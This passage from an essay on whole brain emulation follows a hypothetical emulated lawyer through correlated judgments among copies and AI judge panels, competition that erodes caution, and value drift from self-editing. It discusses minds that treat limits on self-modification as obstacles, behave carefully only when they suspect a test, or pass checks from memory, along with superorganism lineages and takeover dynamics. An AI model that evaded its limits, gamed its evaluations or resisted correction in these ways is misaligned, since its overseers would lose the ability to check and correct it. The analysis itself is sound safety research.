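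Nobody knows what the correlation r would be between the answers of copies of a person. The closest human evidence comes from people who answer the same question repeatedly. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos about the number of small objects in a large container. Averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging one guess each from two people. The correlation between two guesses by the same person was above 0.8 when they were made at the same time and about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart.

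Ines might therefore get better second opinions if her copies first lived apart for a while. Five weeks of separate experience would take 50 minutes of ordinary time. But this would mostly help with passing errors, such as a slip of attention or a bad mood. The copies would probably all keep an assumption about death she had held since childhood. Practice may make the problem worse. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, people who had trained for a task gave nearly the same answer every time, so they gained nothing by asking themselves again and did better by consulting others.

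AI models that judge other models' work have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong together. Across three sets of questions, panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

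AI models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI judges on product descriptions, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that they still shared errors when the researchers varied the model family, the wording of the instructions or the training run.

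Copies can still check Ines's arithmetic, search for facts she missed and argue the other side. But if a thousand of them vote the same way, she may stop worrying when she shouldn't.

### Pausing, batching and bringing other people along

The simplest remedy is for Ines to pause until people answer. She wouldn't experience the wait, even if it lasted a week, and her advisers wouldn't fall further behind. She could also slow to human speed for a conversation and speed up afterwards. Running much slower than that is hardly different from pausing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations as a tenth of a billionth of human speed. An emulation that had run that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

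Pausing deprives Ines of the extra thinking time that made speed attractive, so it makes most sense before irreversible acts. During a pause, a power grid still needs someone to run it, and rivals who don't pause will get ahead.

Ines would lose less time if she sent her questions in batches and worked on something else until the answers came. Space crews can learn to do this. Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, trained people to structure delayed messages so that others could follow them. In simulated missions, crews who used these methods found communication about as effective as it was without a delay. In a laboratory study with 24 teams, however, the training didn't reduce miscommunication. Tekip (2026), in *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure*, reports a recommendation that crews and mission control build trust before the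 mission starts. Likewise, Ines's board could get to know her while she still ran slowly.

Batching doesn't reduce the number of questions. If Ines has ten questions about irreversible acts in each year she experiences, the board will receive about 27 every calendar day. It will have to answer most of them with general rules, but in an unprecedented case nobody has a good rule yet.

Developers could instead emulate several different people and run them all at the same speed. If r is 0.2, five people are equivalent to 2.8 independent judges and ten to 3.6, so the first few advisers add the most. This matters as long as each emulation needs tens of thousands of chips.

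The advisers might not stay different from one another, though. By the end of SIRIUS-19, the crew had become more cohesive, unlike the Concordia crew, and communicated in more similar ways. Emulations that lived together for centuries could come to share each other's mistakes. Developers could restart some of them from early saved states to get a fresh view, but this would erase whatever those advisers had learned, including any good reasons for doubt. Salamon noted that a dictator could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed.

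Wei Dai has suggested a more sheltered arrangement, in which emulated people live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world, away from strange situations and powerful manipulators. A separate AI would take its goals from whatever these people would conclude after careful reflection. Since running them would take too much computing power, the AI would at first learn from ordinary people. Once it was capable enough, it could work out the sheltered group's conclusions for itself, even if ordinary people's values had been corrupted by then.

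The shelter addresses a weakness of emulation. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that even a replica of a mind can behave in unintended ways when it meets different inputs, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. In a familiar world, an emulation is more likely to behave as the original person did, but people would need its advice mainly on unfamiliar questions. One reader told Dai that people who are in a situation may deserve more trust than people who think about it from a distance. Another replied that the sheltered people could choose to have any experience they thought they needed. That is a good answer for most experiences, but they may have to become copies facing deletion to learn what that is like.

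Vladimir Slepnev has pointed out that the sheltered people might conclude they are in a simulation, which could change how they behave. They would also depend on whoever described the outside world to them. If Ines asked whether she could delete a temporary file that had finished its work, they would probably say yes.

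## Would competition among copies favour the less cautious?

An emulation that pauses before every irreversible act gets less done than a rival that doesn't. If customers care mainly about price, the careful emulation will lose work and the money it needs to run copies of itself. Caution could therefore become rare even if no individual emulation became less cautious.

### How caution could be crowded out

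Suppose Ines competes for contract work with another emulated lawyer, Marco. They are equally skilled, but Ines consults her ethics board before she deletes a copy, while Marco deletes his without hesitating. Her delays cost money, so Marco can charge less. He wins more clients and spends the income on hardware for more copies of himself, who share his attitude. The extra lawyers push down the price of reading a contract until it no longer covers the cost of Ines's delays. She has to give up some of her hardware, which another copy of Marco then rents.

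Human firms compete like this too, but children don't reliably inherit their parents' attitudes and need decades to grow up and learn a trade. A copy has all of the original's values and can start work at once. Hanson (1994) concludes in *If Uploads Come First* that natural selection could once again change human values about as fast as the world changes.

His example is also a contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her the money to buy hardware for a copy, and she agrees if she expects the copy to repay the loan and still find life worth living. Most emulations might refuse such offers. But the few who accepted would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest that any of them would work for. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers grew, and a large share of the profession could be copies of one person.

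Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost and whatever it takes to make two productive emulations compete for the work. *The Age of Em* predicts that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. Ines might still afford her ethics board at the top of that range, but probably not at the bottom.

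Hanson expects the most successful lineages of emulations to be those that earn the best long-term return on new copies and new skills. Emulations who copied themselves just because they liked the company would multiply for a while and then fall behind. Financial prudence could therefore spread while worries about deletion died out.

### How quickly it could happen

Suppose 99% of emulations are cautious, and caution lowers a lineage's growth rate by five percentage points per period, compounded continuously. At first there are 99 cautious emulations for every incautious one. That ratio shrinks by about 5% each period, and the two groups are equal when

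99 × e^(−0.05t) = 1, so t = ln(99) / 0.05 ≈ 92

After another 92 periods, only 1% of emulations are cautious. Stricter screening at the start doesn't delay this for long. If only one emulation in a million were incautious at first, incautious emulations would still make up half the population after about 276 periods. Reducing the disadvantage of being cautious helps more. With a gap of one percentage point, the cautious share would take 460 periods to fall from the original 99% to half.

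Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that, on standard economic models, an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or less. If a period lasted two weeks, 92 periods would take about three and a half years.

Cautious emulations might lose the competition even while growing in number. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a group can lose by dying out or by becoming an ever smaller share of the population. A small cautious minority could still look after its own copies, but it couldn't stop the majority from doing something irreversible to everyone.

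Bostrom mainly worries about losing love, humour and perhaps consciousness. In one of his scenarios, emulations save money by hiring specialised mental modules to do their arithmetic, choose their words and even make their personal decisions. Doing these things oneself becomes like growing one's own vegetables, and the emulations that still do so are gradually outcompeted. Thinking hard about a strange moral question could become a hobby of the same kind. Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will lead somewhere better, though he doesn't predict this outcome.

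### What has to be true first

Competition can't make caution rarer unless emulations differ in how cautious they are. If developers scanned one careful person and controlled all the copying, the emulations would hardly differ at first. Bostrom thinks developers could nearly eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But emulations might change as they learned or gained new abilities, and he doubts anyone could foresee all the effects. He also assumes that some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead. If a few of them were among the people scanned, the competition could begin without any copying errors.

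For competition to favour the less cautious, caution also has to be expensive, and some of it isn't. *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their experience. Ines's habit of saving her copies could therefore survive fierce competition. Restarting them would cost much more, because a running copy needs hardware that could be earning money, so competition might leave a great many saved copies that nobody ever restarts.

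People will copy emulations freely only if the hardware is cheap enough. As long as an emulation costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run, no one will run a thousand of them to read contracts. Wages fall to the cost of hardware only if workers multiply faster than the other things they need. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* discusses this condition for AI workers and gives the American railway network as an example of something very hard to double.

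*Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* objects that emulations might soon gather vast new resources by surrounding the sun with solar collectors, in which case ordinary economics might not apply. The emulations would be rich for a while, but Bostrom observes that even if they expanded in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow more slowly than an unrestricted population of copies.

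Finally, someone has to want the copies' labour. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that emulations arrive before AI built from scratch can do the same jobs. If such AI were already cheaper, it would put most emulations out of work, cautious or not.

### Lineages that accept deletion

Shulman describes a way of working in which Ines's doubts would put her at a disadvantage of far more than 5%. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. *The Age of Em* estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three. If wages were close to the cost of hardware, an emulation who refused to work this way might not earn enough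 to pay for its hardware.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. The members needn't be unusually selfless, because they may see deletion as forgetting rather than death, as Hanson expects. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

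The lineages of people who regard deletion as forgetting would multiply whether or not those people are right, because the view saves money. If nearly all emulations eventually held it, their agreement would be very poor evidence that it was true.

Shulman also expects lineages to experiment on their own members. Suppose a firm tries a drastic training method on 1,000 copies of one worker, and the method doubles the output of about 1% of them and ruins the rest. The firm can copy one of the successes and delete the roughly 990 damaged minds. He thinks altering the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery would probably leave most emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a lineage that refused to try would miss the occasional success.

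### Separate risks and shared risks

Competition doesn't remove every kind of caution. If 1,000 copies in a lineage each take an independent gamble that is equally likely to destroy the copy or turn it into three, about 500 disappear and the other 500 become 1,500. The lineage grows by about half each round and reaches roughly 58,000 copies after ten rounds.

Now suppose a single coin toss decides the fate of every copy. The lineage then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. If it survives, it has about 59 million copies, so the average over all outcomes is the same as before. But a rival lineage that refused to gamble and stayed at 1,000 copies would almost certainly outlast it. The lineage whose copies tossed separate coins would far outnumber that rival.

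Biologists and economists have worked out this difference in general terms. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concludes that in a changing environment, selection favours individuals who are less averse to risks that strike them separately than to risks that strike them all at once.

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes creatures that choose between two actions. In 60% of generations, the first action gives each creature that chose it three offspring and the second gives none. In the other 40%, the results are reversed. If every creature always chooses the first action, they all die out in the first bad generation. The population grows fastest when each creature chooses the first action 60% of the time. If each creature's luck is independent, however, always choosing the first action is best. The population then grows 17.6% faster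 per generation than the fastest-growing population with shared luck, and is about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations.

Copies of one emulation tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a lineage that adopts an untested idea everywhere risks losing all its copies to the same mistake. Lineages that survived for a long time would probably keep saved states in several places and try new methods on a few copies first. They would keep options open for the lineage but care little about what happened to any one copy.

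The first emulations might not draw this distinction well. *To maximize or randomize?* notes that people don't necessarily recognise which risks are shared when they make everyday decisions.

Success that passes from parent to offspring may further encourage gambling. *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving* (2021) finds that populations grow even faster when offspring tend to share their parent's luck. Heller and Robson suggest this may explain why people today like a small chance of a very large gain. An emulation's copies inherit all of its training, so one success can make up for hundreds of failures.

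### How bold would the survivors be?

Hanson and Shulman disagree about how careful a lineage would be with risks to all its copies. In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson argues that lineages that maximise the average logarithm of their growth will win out over many periods. Such a lineage treats halving as just as bad as doubling is good, so it would turn down a fair bet of half its copies.

Wei Dai replied with an example. A cautious creature always leaves 100 offspring, while a risky one leaves either 1 or 1,000 with equal chance, and all the risky ones get the same result in each round. The risky strategy gives about 500 offspring on average, but one good round and one bad round multiply the risky population by 1,000 and the cautious one by 10,000. After many rounds, the cautious population will almost certainly be larger, although the risky one still has a higher average because of a tiny chance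 that it grows enormously. Dai used the example to dispute Hanson's derivation, but it also shows why caution about shared risks usually leads to more descendants.

Shulman considered a single decisive gamble in which a lineage could seize the whole solar system before anyone else left it. He argued that a 1% chance of total victory would be worth as much to that lineage as an equal share in a division among 100 lineages. Hanson answered that selection couldn't have prepared anyone for the last gamble in history, because nobody had lived through one before. He is probably right about habits that developed through selection, but an emulation can also reason, and it might persuade itself that this gamble was different.

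### Dangers that fall on everyone

A lineage can be careful about its own survival and still be very dangerous to others. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own lives would have a strong reason not to attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard the loss as routine deletion and replace its members using what it captured. To recover, it would need to double in size a little over three times, which would take about ten weeks if it doubled every three weeks.

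The example assumes that the attacker can count on keeping a tenth of its population. If retaliation might also destroy every saved state, the attack becomes a shared risk, and a lineage that often took such risks wouldn't last. *The Age of Em* also predicts that emulations will fear war's destruction, even if they don't fear death. This caution would protect the other power only while that power could threaten the whole lineage.

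Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggests that the difference between separate and shared risks may explain why people worry less about car accidents than about war or ecological collapse. But worrying about a disaster is different from refusing to cause one. A lineage that builds a shelter may survive when others die, but one that gives up a profitable technology because it might kill everyone gets no such advantage if the others keep using it.

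Suppose a technology raises growth by five percentage points per period, but each period in which anyone uses it carries a 1% chance of destroying every emulation. One lineage in a hundred uses it at first. After 92 periods, there is about a 40% chance that anyone is left, and if anyone is, the users make up half of the population. Otherwise everybody is dead, including those who refused the technology. Caution never puts a lineage ahead. If an accident could destroy only the lineage responsible, the cautious lineages would easily outlast any single user. Collins makes a similar point about patience in *Impatience and aggregate risk*. If everyone dies, nobody's preferences matter, so only the outcomes with survivors shape what later generations are like.

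Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when changes that help individuals reproduce drive their species to extinction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* treats this as the most extreme conflict between what is good for an organism and what is good for its species. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, soil microbes make enzymes that release food for themselves and their neighbours. In an isolated patch, microbes that invest less in the enzymes always do better, so investment falls until there is too little food and the population dies out. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* notes that such extinctions occur in many ecological models, but field and laboratory researchers have paid them little attention. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how common it is.

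### Customers who would pay for care

Customers may prefer a cautious emulation if mistakes cost them money. Suppose one emulation, Ines, charges 105 to read a contract and another, Marco, charges 100. One in a thousand of Marco's contracts contains a mistake that costs the client 10,000, or 10 per contract on average, while Ines makes no such mistakes. A client who understands this will hire Ines. But if the mistake instead harms a stranger who can't sue, the client saves 5 by hiring Marco.

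*The Age of Em* predicts that successful emulations would be unusually conscientious and agreeable, and that employers would want workers whose output varies little. It also expects employers to put emulations into simulations indistinguishable from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect it was being tested and be especially loyal. Loyalty would prevent theft but could also discourage an emulation from objecting when its employer asked for something unprecedented.

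Hanson's 1994 article mentions rules that could make more kinds of caution a competitive advantage. A court could hold all the copies of one person responsible for what any of them did, and lenders could refuse a whole lineage after one copy deliberately defaulted. Either rule would make a single copy's recklessness a risk to its whole lineage, and surviving lineages would learn to avoid such risks. This would work for frauds and explosions, as long as somebody survived to make a claim. It would protect deleted copies only if the law counted them as victims.

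### Motives fixed in a saved state

Selection might have less effect if cautious emulations could preserve their motives exactly. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state and testing copies of it in staged situations to see where their loyalties lie. If the copies passed, the state's owners could start any number of new copies from it and delete each one before experience changed its values. A cautious emulation could staff an entire bureaucracy with such copies without value drift.

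The method is awkward for Ines because she could preserve her other cautious habits only by accepting the routine deletion of her copies. It would preserve Marco's motives just as well. It also doesn't prevent competition between lineages, so if her fixed lineage grew more slowly than his, it would fall behind at the same rate as before.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that fixed, shared values would have greater drawbacks than Shulman thinks. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A lineage that kept returning to the same saved state would therefore innovate less. Firms and families share values to some extent, but nations do so much less, which suggests the drawbacks grow with size.

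Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. A copy could agree before it started that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such agreements would still favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but probably with less selection pressure than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

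His criticism is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. It gives less reason to expect Ines's kind of caution to survive, since a market based on these contracts would still favour lineages willing to sign them. Her copy agreed at nine o'clock and changed its mind at ten to ten, but in Hanson's market the contract would determine what happened to it.

### Protecting the cautious from their rivals

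How badly a cautious lineage loses depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. If its property were secure, a lineage that made few copies could live on its savings as its share of the population fell. Hanson says in *Racing Toward The Spike* that limiting copies might even turn a modest sum into a fortune for a few descendants. Without security, a faster-growing rival could take the lineage's hardware, or steal a copy of Ines and force millions of duplicates to work.

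Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also favour sharing the technology openly if computers can be kept secure.

A government could protect caution more directly by taxing the incautious. Bostrom suggests taxing practices such as outsourcing one's mind, with the revenue used to support the ways of life people value. If a tax removed four of Marco's five percentage points of extra growth, Ines's kind would take 460 periods to fall to half instead of 92. If it removed all five, Marco would have no advantage.

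But a country that imposed such a tax might grow more slowly than its neighbours, and countries would then compete in the same way. Shulman expects some governments to abandon their rules rather than fall behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world with a single highest decision-making power, could control the process for long. That power could be a democratic government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

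Saved states could make such an alliance easier to form. Shulman describes inspection teams of copies from each side, who could send only short, public messages. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. A ruling lineage could also assign a loyal copy to watch each resident. That might stop secret copying, which *The Age of Em* describes as hard to police, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent.

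Bostrom recognises this danger and doesn't claim that creating a singleton would be wise now. Creating one could close off more options than almost any other measure meant to keep options open. Shulman advises starting earlier, by carefully choosing and testing the first emulations, since their lineages may later decide who can make copies.

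## Would an emulation that can edit itself stay cautious?

Choosing a careful person to copy helps only if the emulation stays like that person. An emulation is software, so it or its owners could change how it remembers, concentrates or feels. Ines might edit herself to read contracts faster, or to feel less troubled when she stops a copy.

### Why a careful mind would refuse

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the standard argument that agents protect their goals from change. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applies it to AI systems of any design, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a short version. An agent judges a proposed edit by its current goals. If the edit would change those goals, the later version would spend its whole future pursuing something else, which looks terrible to the current agent. An agent that loves books would refuse an edit that made it want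 to burn them. It would also study itself closely before editing anything, in case a harmless-looking change affected its goals.

In a popular thought experiment that makes the same point, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. Eth similarly presumes that emulations would avoid edits that turned them into agents they didn't want to be. If Ines values caution, she has a reason to refuse an edit that would remove it.

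Omohundro allows three exceptions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might gain by making itself want revenge no matter what it loses and letting its rivals see the change, because they would then leave it alone. A careful emulation that feared thieves could therefore have a good reason to make itself less careful.

A larger problem is that the argument applies only to what a mind values, and people don't always value their caution. Ines might see her hesitation as a fault, as people do when they seek treatment for anxiety. She wants to avoid wronging her copies, and if she became confident that she could avoid that without hesitating, she would have no reason to keep the habit.

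Her exact goal also matters. Omohundro describes a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the number and stop playing chess. If Ines mainly wants to stop feeling guilty about her copies, she can treat them better or edit out the guilt, and the edit is easier. She is safer if she wants the copies not to be wronged, however she feels about it.

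### A hundred small steps

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a weaker pill, which makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi could give the money to charity and remain almost as peaceful as before. Suppose he would accept five such pills but no more. After the fifth, he is slightly less peaceful, and this changed Gandhi is willing to take five more. He eventually becomes a murderer through a series of choices, each of which he could defend when he made it.

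Suppose Ines will wait up to 100 hours for her ethics board before an irreversible act. An edit that makes her work faster also cuts her patience by 2%, so she will now wait 98 hours. She considers this a fair price. If she makes 100 such edits, the share of her original patience that remains is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

She will then wait about 13 hours. If she makes one edit per month of her own time, this takes her a little over eight years, or three ordinary days at a speed ratio of 1,000.

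The loss could also speed up, because Ines uses her caution to judge the edits. Suppose a version of her with half the original patience will accept percentage cuts twice as large. Each edit then removes two of the original 100 hours, so she has no patience left after 50 edits.

These figures assume that every edit pushes her patience in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower it by 2%, the typical change after 100 edits would be only about 20% either way. A steady push needs a cause, and competition is an obvious one, since waiting costs money.

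But even random changes don't correct themselves. If edits leave Ines willing to wait 80 hours instead of 100, she will judge the next edit by her new standards and have no particular wish to get back to 100. People's values also change as they grow up, and most adults wouldn't want their childhood values back. Ines may want to learn and change too, so she can't refuse every edit that would alter what she cares about. She needs a way to tell growth from loss, but she will be judging with values that have already changed.

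### Edits with side effects

An edit can also reduce caution when nobody intended it to. Suppose Ines makes 100 edits to improve her memory or save energy, and each has a 99% chance of leaving her caution intact. The chance that it survives all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 95% chance of survival, the risk from each edit would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

Nobody has edited an emulation, but doctors change brain chemistry every day. Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain control movement. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. These drugs are meant to help patients move, but they can also weaken self-control in several ways, including compulsive gambling in some patients.

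Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and published their full results in 2010. When they first presented the data, MDedge reported that 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had an impulse-control disorder, compared with 7% of the others. Compulsive gambling affected 3.5% of patients on the drugs and 1.6% of the others, and compulsive buying affected 7.2% and 2.9%, respectively.

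Parkinson's disease itself doesn't seem to cause impulsive behaviour. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 patients who had not started treatment with 143 healthy people. About a fifth of each group reported some impulsive or related behaviour.

Later studies in other countries found the same link with the drugs. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, report rates of the disorder of 15.4% with agonists and 6.9% without them among 470 patients in Luxembourg. A Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found an association in a group of only 90 Brazilian patients.

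The most worrying figures come from a study that followed 411 patients for about three years. Among those who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 52% of people who ever took an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12% of people who never took one. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), the patients were relatively young, which may have inflated these rates. Of 30 patients with disorders who stopped taking the drugs, about half still had the problem a year later.

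Gambling differs from deleting a copy without asking anyone, but resisting either temptation requires stopping before an act one may regret. These drugs weaken that ability in many people. Judged by their effects, a 1% risk per edit looks optimistic, although a drug reaches the whole brain and a software edit might change only certain cells.

It is less clear whether Ines would notice. According to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, many patients don't consider their symptoms a problem, and their families often describe the symptoms differently. However, in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, patients and caregivers filled in the same questionnaires separately, and their answers showed no consistent difference. Both findings could be right, because a patient can accurately report how often he gambles and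 see nothing wrong with it. Ines might likewise keep an honest record of every copy she deleted and feel no need to show it to her ethics board.

### Brain chemistry and harm to others

Brain chemistry also affects how willing people are to hurt someone else. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, and on other occasions gave them a placebo or a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, explain that citalopram made people less likely to approve of killing one person to save several, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. Nearly all of the effect came from people who scored high on empathy.

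Those dilemmas were imaginary, so *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) used real money and mildly painful electric shocks. In one experiment, 89 people took either citalopram or a placebo and made 172 choices between more money for themselves and fewer shocks for either themselves or a stranger. The experimenters then carried out one of the choices. People on the placebo valued sparing a stranger one shock at 44p on average, and sparing themselves one at 35p. On citalopram, the figures were 73p and 60p.

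In the other experiment, 86 people took levodopa or a placebo. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session and no longer protected the stranger significantly more than themselves. Levodopa's effect was weaker than citalopram's.

Crockett and colleagues suggest that people usually take extra care with strangers because they can't tell how much a shock hurts someone else. Levodopa may weaken this "moral risk aversion", as they call it, by making people less uncertain about what others feel. Alternatively, they suggest, dopamine may make people quicker to seek a reward when they are not in danger themselves. If the first explanation is right, Ines could lose some of her caution by editing herself. She is careful with her copies partly because she doesn't know what deletion means for them, and an edit could make her feel sure without her learning anything about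 it.

More reluctance to harm isn't always better, either. *Normal Human Variation* points out that the dilemmas in the 2010 study often have no agreed answer. The students who rejected a vaccine that would have saved more children than it killed were also reluctant to cause harm. The drug studies therefore show that chemistry can raise or lower a person's caution, but not what level of caution an emulation's makers should aim for.

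### Copying errors that take time to show

An emulation could lose its caution even if nobody edited it. The brain changes as it learns, and an emulation must reproduce the rules for those changes as well as the brain's wiring.

Researchers understand the brain's fastest processes best. They have equations for how a neuron responds to signals over thousandths of a second and can check them against recordings. They know much less about how connections between neurons strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, or how new ones form over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on genes, proteins and hormones inside the cell. To learn how they work, researchers would need to watch the same connections change in a living brain, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. They can study living neurons in a dish, but the neurons may behave quite differently there than in a real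 brain.

An emulation without any rules for learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories. Slightly wrong rules could be harder to detect. The emulation would probably wake up recognisable as Ines, remember her childhood and read contracts well. Over the following months, though, its moods and response to reward might change like those of someone who had taken a drug for years. The brain's robustness might not prevent this, because it evolved to cope with injury and ageing, not programming errors.

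Suppose a wrong rule reduces Ines's caution by 0.1% each day she experiences. After a week of tests, 99.3% of it would remain, which would look like success. After three years, only a third would remain. At five times human speed, a three-year test would take about seven months. Hardware at $40,000 an hour would bring the cost to about $210 million. If the makers found the mistake, they could fix it in the next emulation, but they would have to run the test again.

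Wrong rules could also push the other way and make an emulation too timid to act when it needs to.

### Comparing her with the original

Developers could save Ines's state before any edits and then put the edited and unedited versions in the same situations, which would give them a better comparison than any drug trial in human patients has had.

Developers should compare each new version with the original as well as with the version just before it. Suppose the original pauses in 90% of test cases and an edit lowers this to 88%. Developers would need about 3,800 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. But after a hundred edits that each cut the rate by 2% of its previous value, the latest version would pause in only about 12% of cases, and twenty cases would be enough to reveal so large a drop from the original.

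Unedited copies of Ines could also decide which edits to allow. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a similar solution, in which Gandhi sets a limit of five pills in advance. To enforce the limit, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. If the original Ines will accept a total loss of 5%, she will approve two cuts of 2% and refuse the third. A series of edited versions, each asked only about the next cut, would approve every one.

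For this to work, the edited versions must be unable to overrule or replace the original, and the original has to stay the same. If she keeps running, her experiences will change her too. If developers restart her from the saved state for every decision, she won't remember why she refused a similar edit before, and will have to rely on notes that somebody else may have written. She also shares all of Ines's old mistakes. If Ines never thought a stopped copy could have a claim to live, the original won't object to an edit that makes stopping copies easier.

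Developers might instead forbid Ines to edit herself, or allow only one edit a year. Omohundro doubts that such barriers can hold, because a clever system that wants to improve itself will treat them as problems to solve. Even a system that felt sick at the thought of changing its own code could build another program to do the improved thinking for it. This is a strong objection to imposing limits on a system that wants to escape them, but it matters less if Ines agrees with the limit. The best time to set one is therefore while she is still cautious. But no limit on editing can stop her from changing through ordinary experience, unless it also stops her from learning.

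Restarting the saved state reverses an edit more completely than stopping a drug does. But the edited Ines may have lived for years since the edit and may want to continue. If developers replace her with the earlier version, they do to her what she does to her copies. They would have to decide whether replacing her is killing her before they could use their main way of undoing a mistake.

### Would the tester recognise a loss?

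All of these checks depend on someone noticing that the edited version has become less cautious. This is easy if she starts to gamble with her firm's money, but much harder in situations nobody has faced before, where people most need her to be careful.

Suppose an edit makes Ines much better at philosophy, and she stops hesitating before she deletes duplicates. She says she now understands why deleting them is harmless. She may have lost her caution, or she may have found the answer it was meant to give her time to find. The unedited Ines can't tell which, because she doesn't know the answer. She could ask for the argument, but if the edited Ines is much cleverer, she might be convinced by a bad one.

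Ines could also pass a test from memory. If the testers ask about deleting copies, a version of Ines that has learned the rule "ask the board first" will follow it even if it no longer notices when a situation is new. That version would pass the test but act carelessly when it faced a problem the testers hadn't listed.

The testers can partly solve this, because a case has to be new only to Ines. They could give her a decision in medicine or engineering that experts understand well but she knows nothing about. The experts could then judge whether she noticed what she didn't know, asked a sensible person and avoided steps she couldn't reverse. She shouldn't be able to tell the cases from real work, or she might be careful only because she suspects a test.

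Such tests could show that she still handles ignorance well, but not that she would recognise a new moral problem, because the experts have to know in advance what she ought to notice. The testers could ask her to keep taking easy precautions even when she is sure they are unnecessary. If the philosophical Ines still saves the duplicates and tells her board what she has concluded, other people have time to check her argument. If she won't take even easy precautions in case she is wrong, they should worry, however good the argument sounds.

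### Is a partly corrupted mind less dangerous?

Some supporters of emulation think it would be safer than building an AI from scratch, even if these checks sometimes failed. An AI built from scratch could end up with goals that leave no place for people. An emulation starts with human values, so even if a few edits damaged them, it might still like company, dislike cruelty and want the world to contain music. A future under such a mind could be much worse than the best possible one but still much better than extinction.

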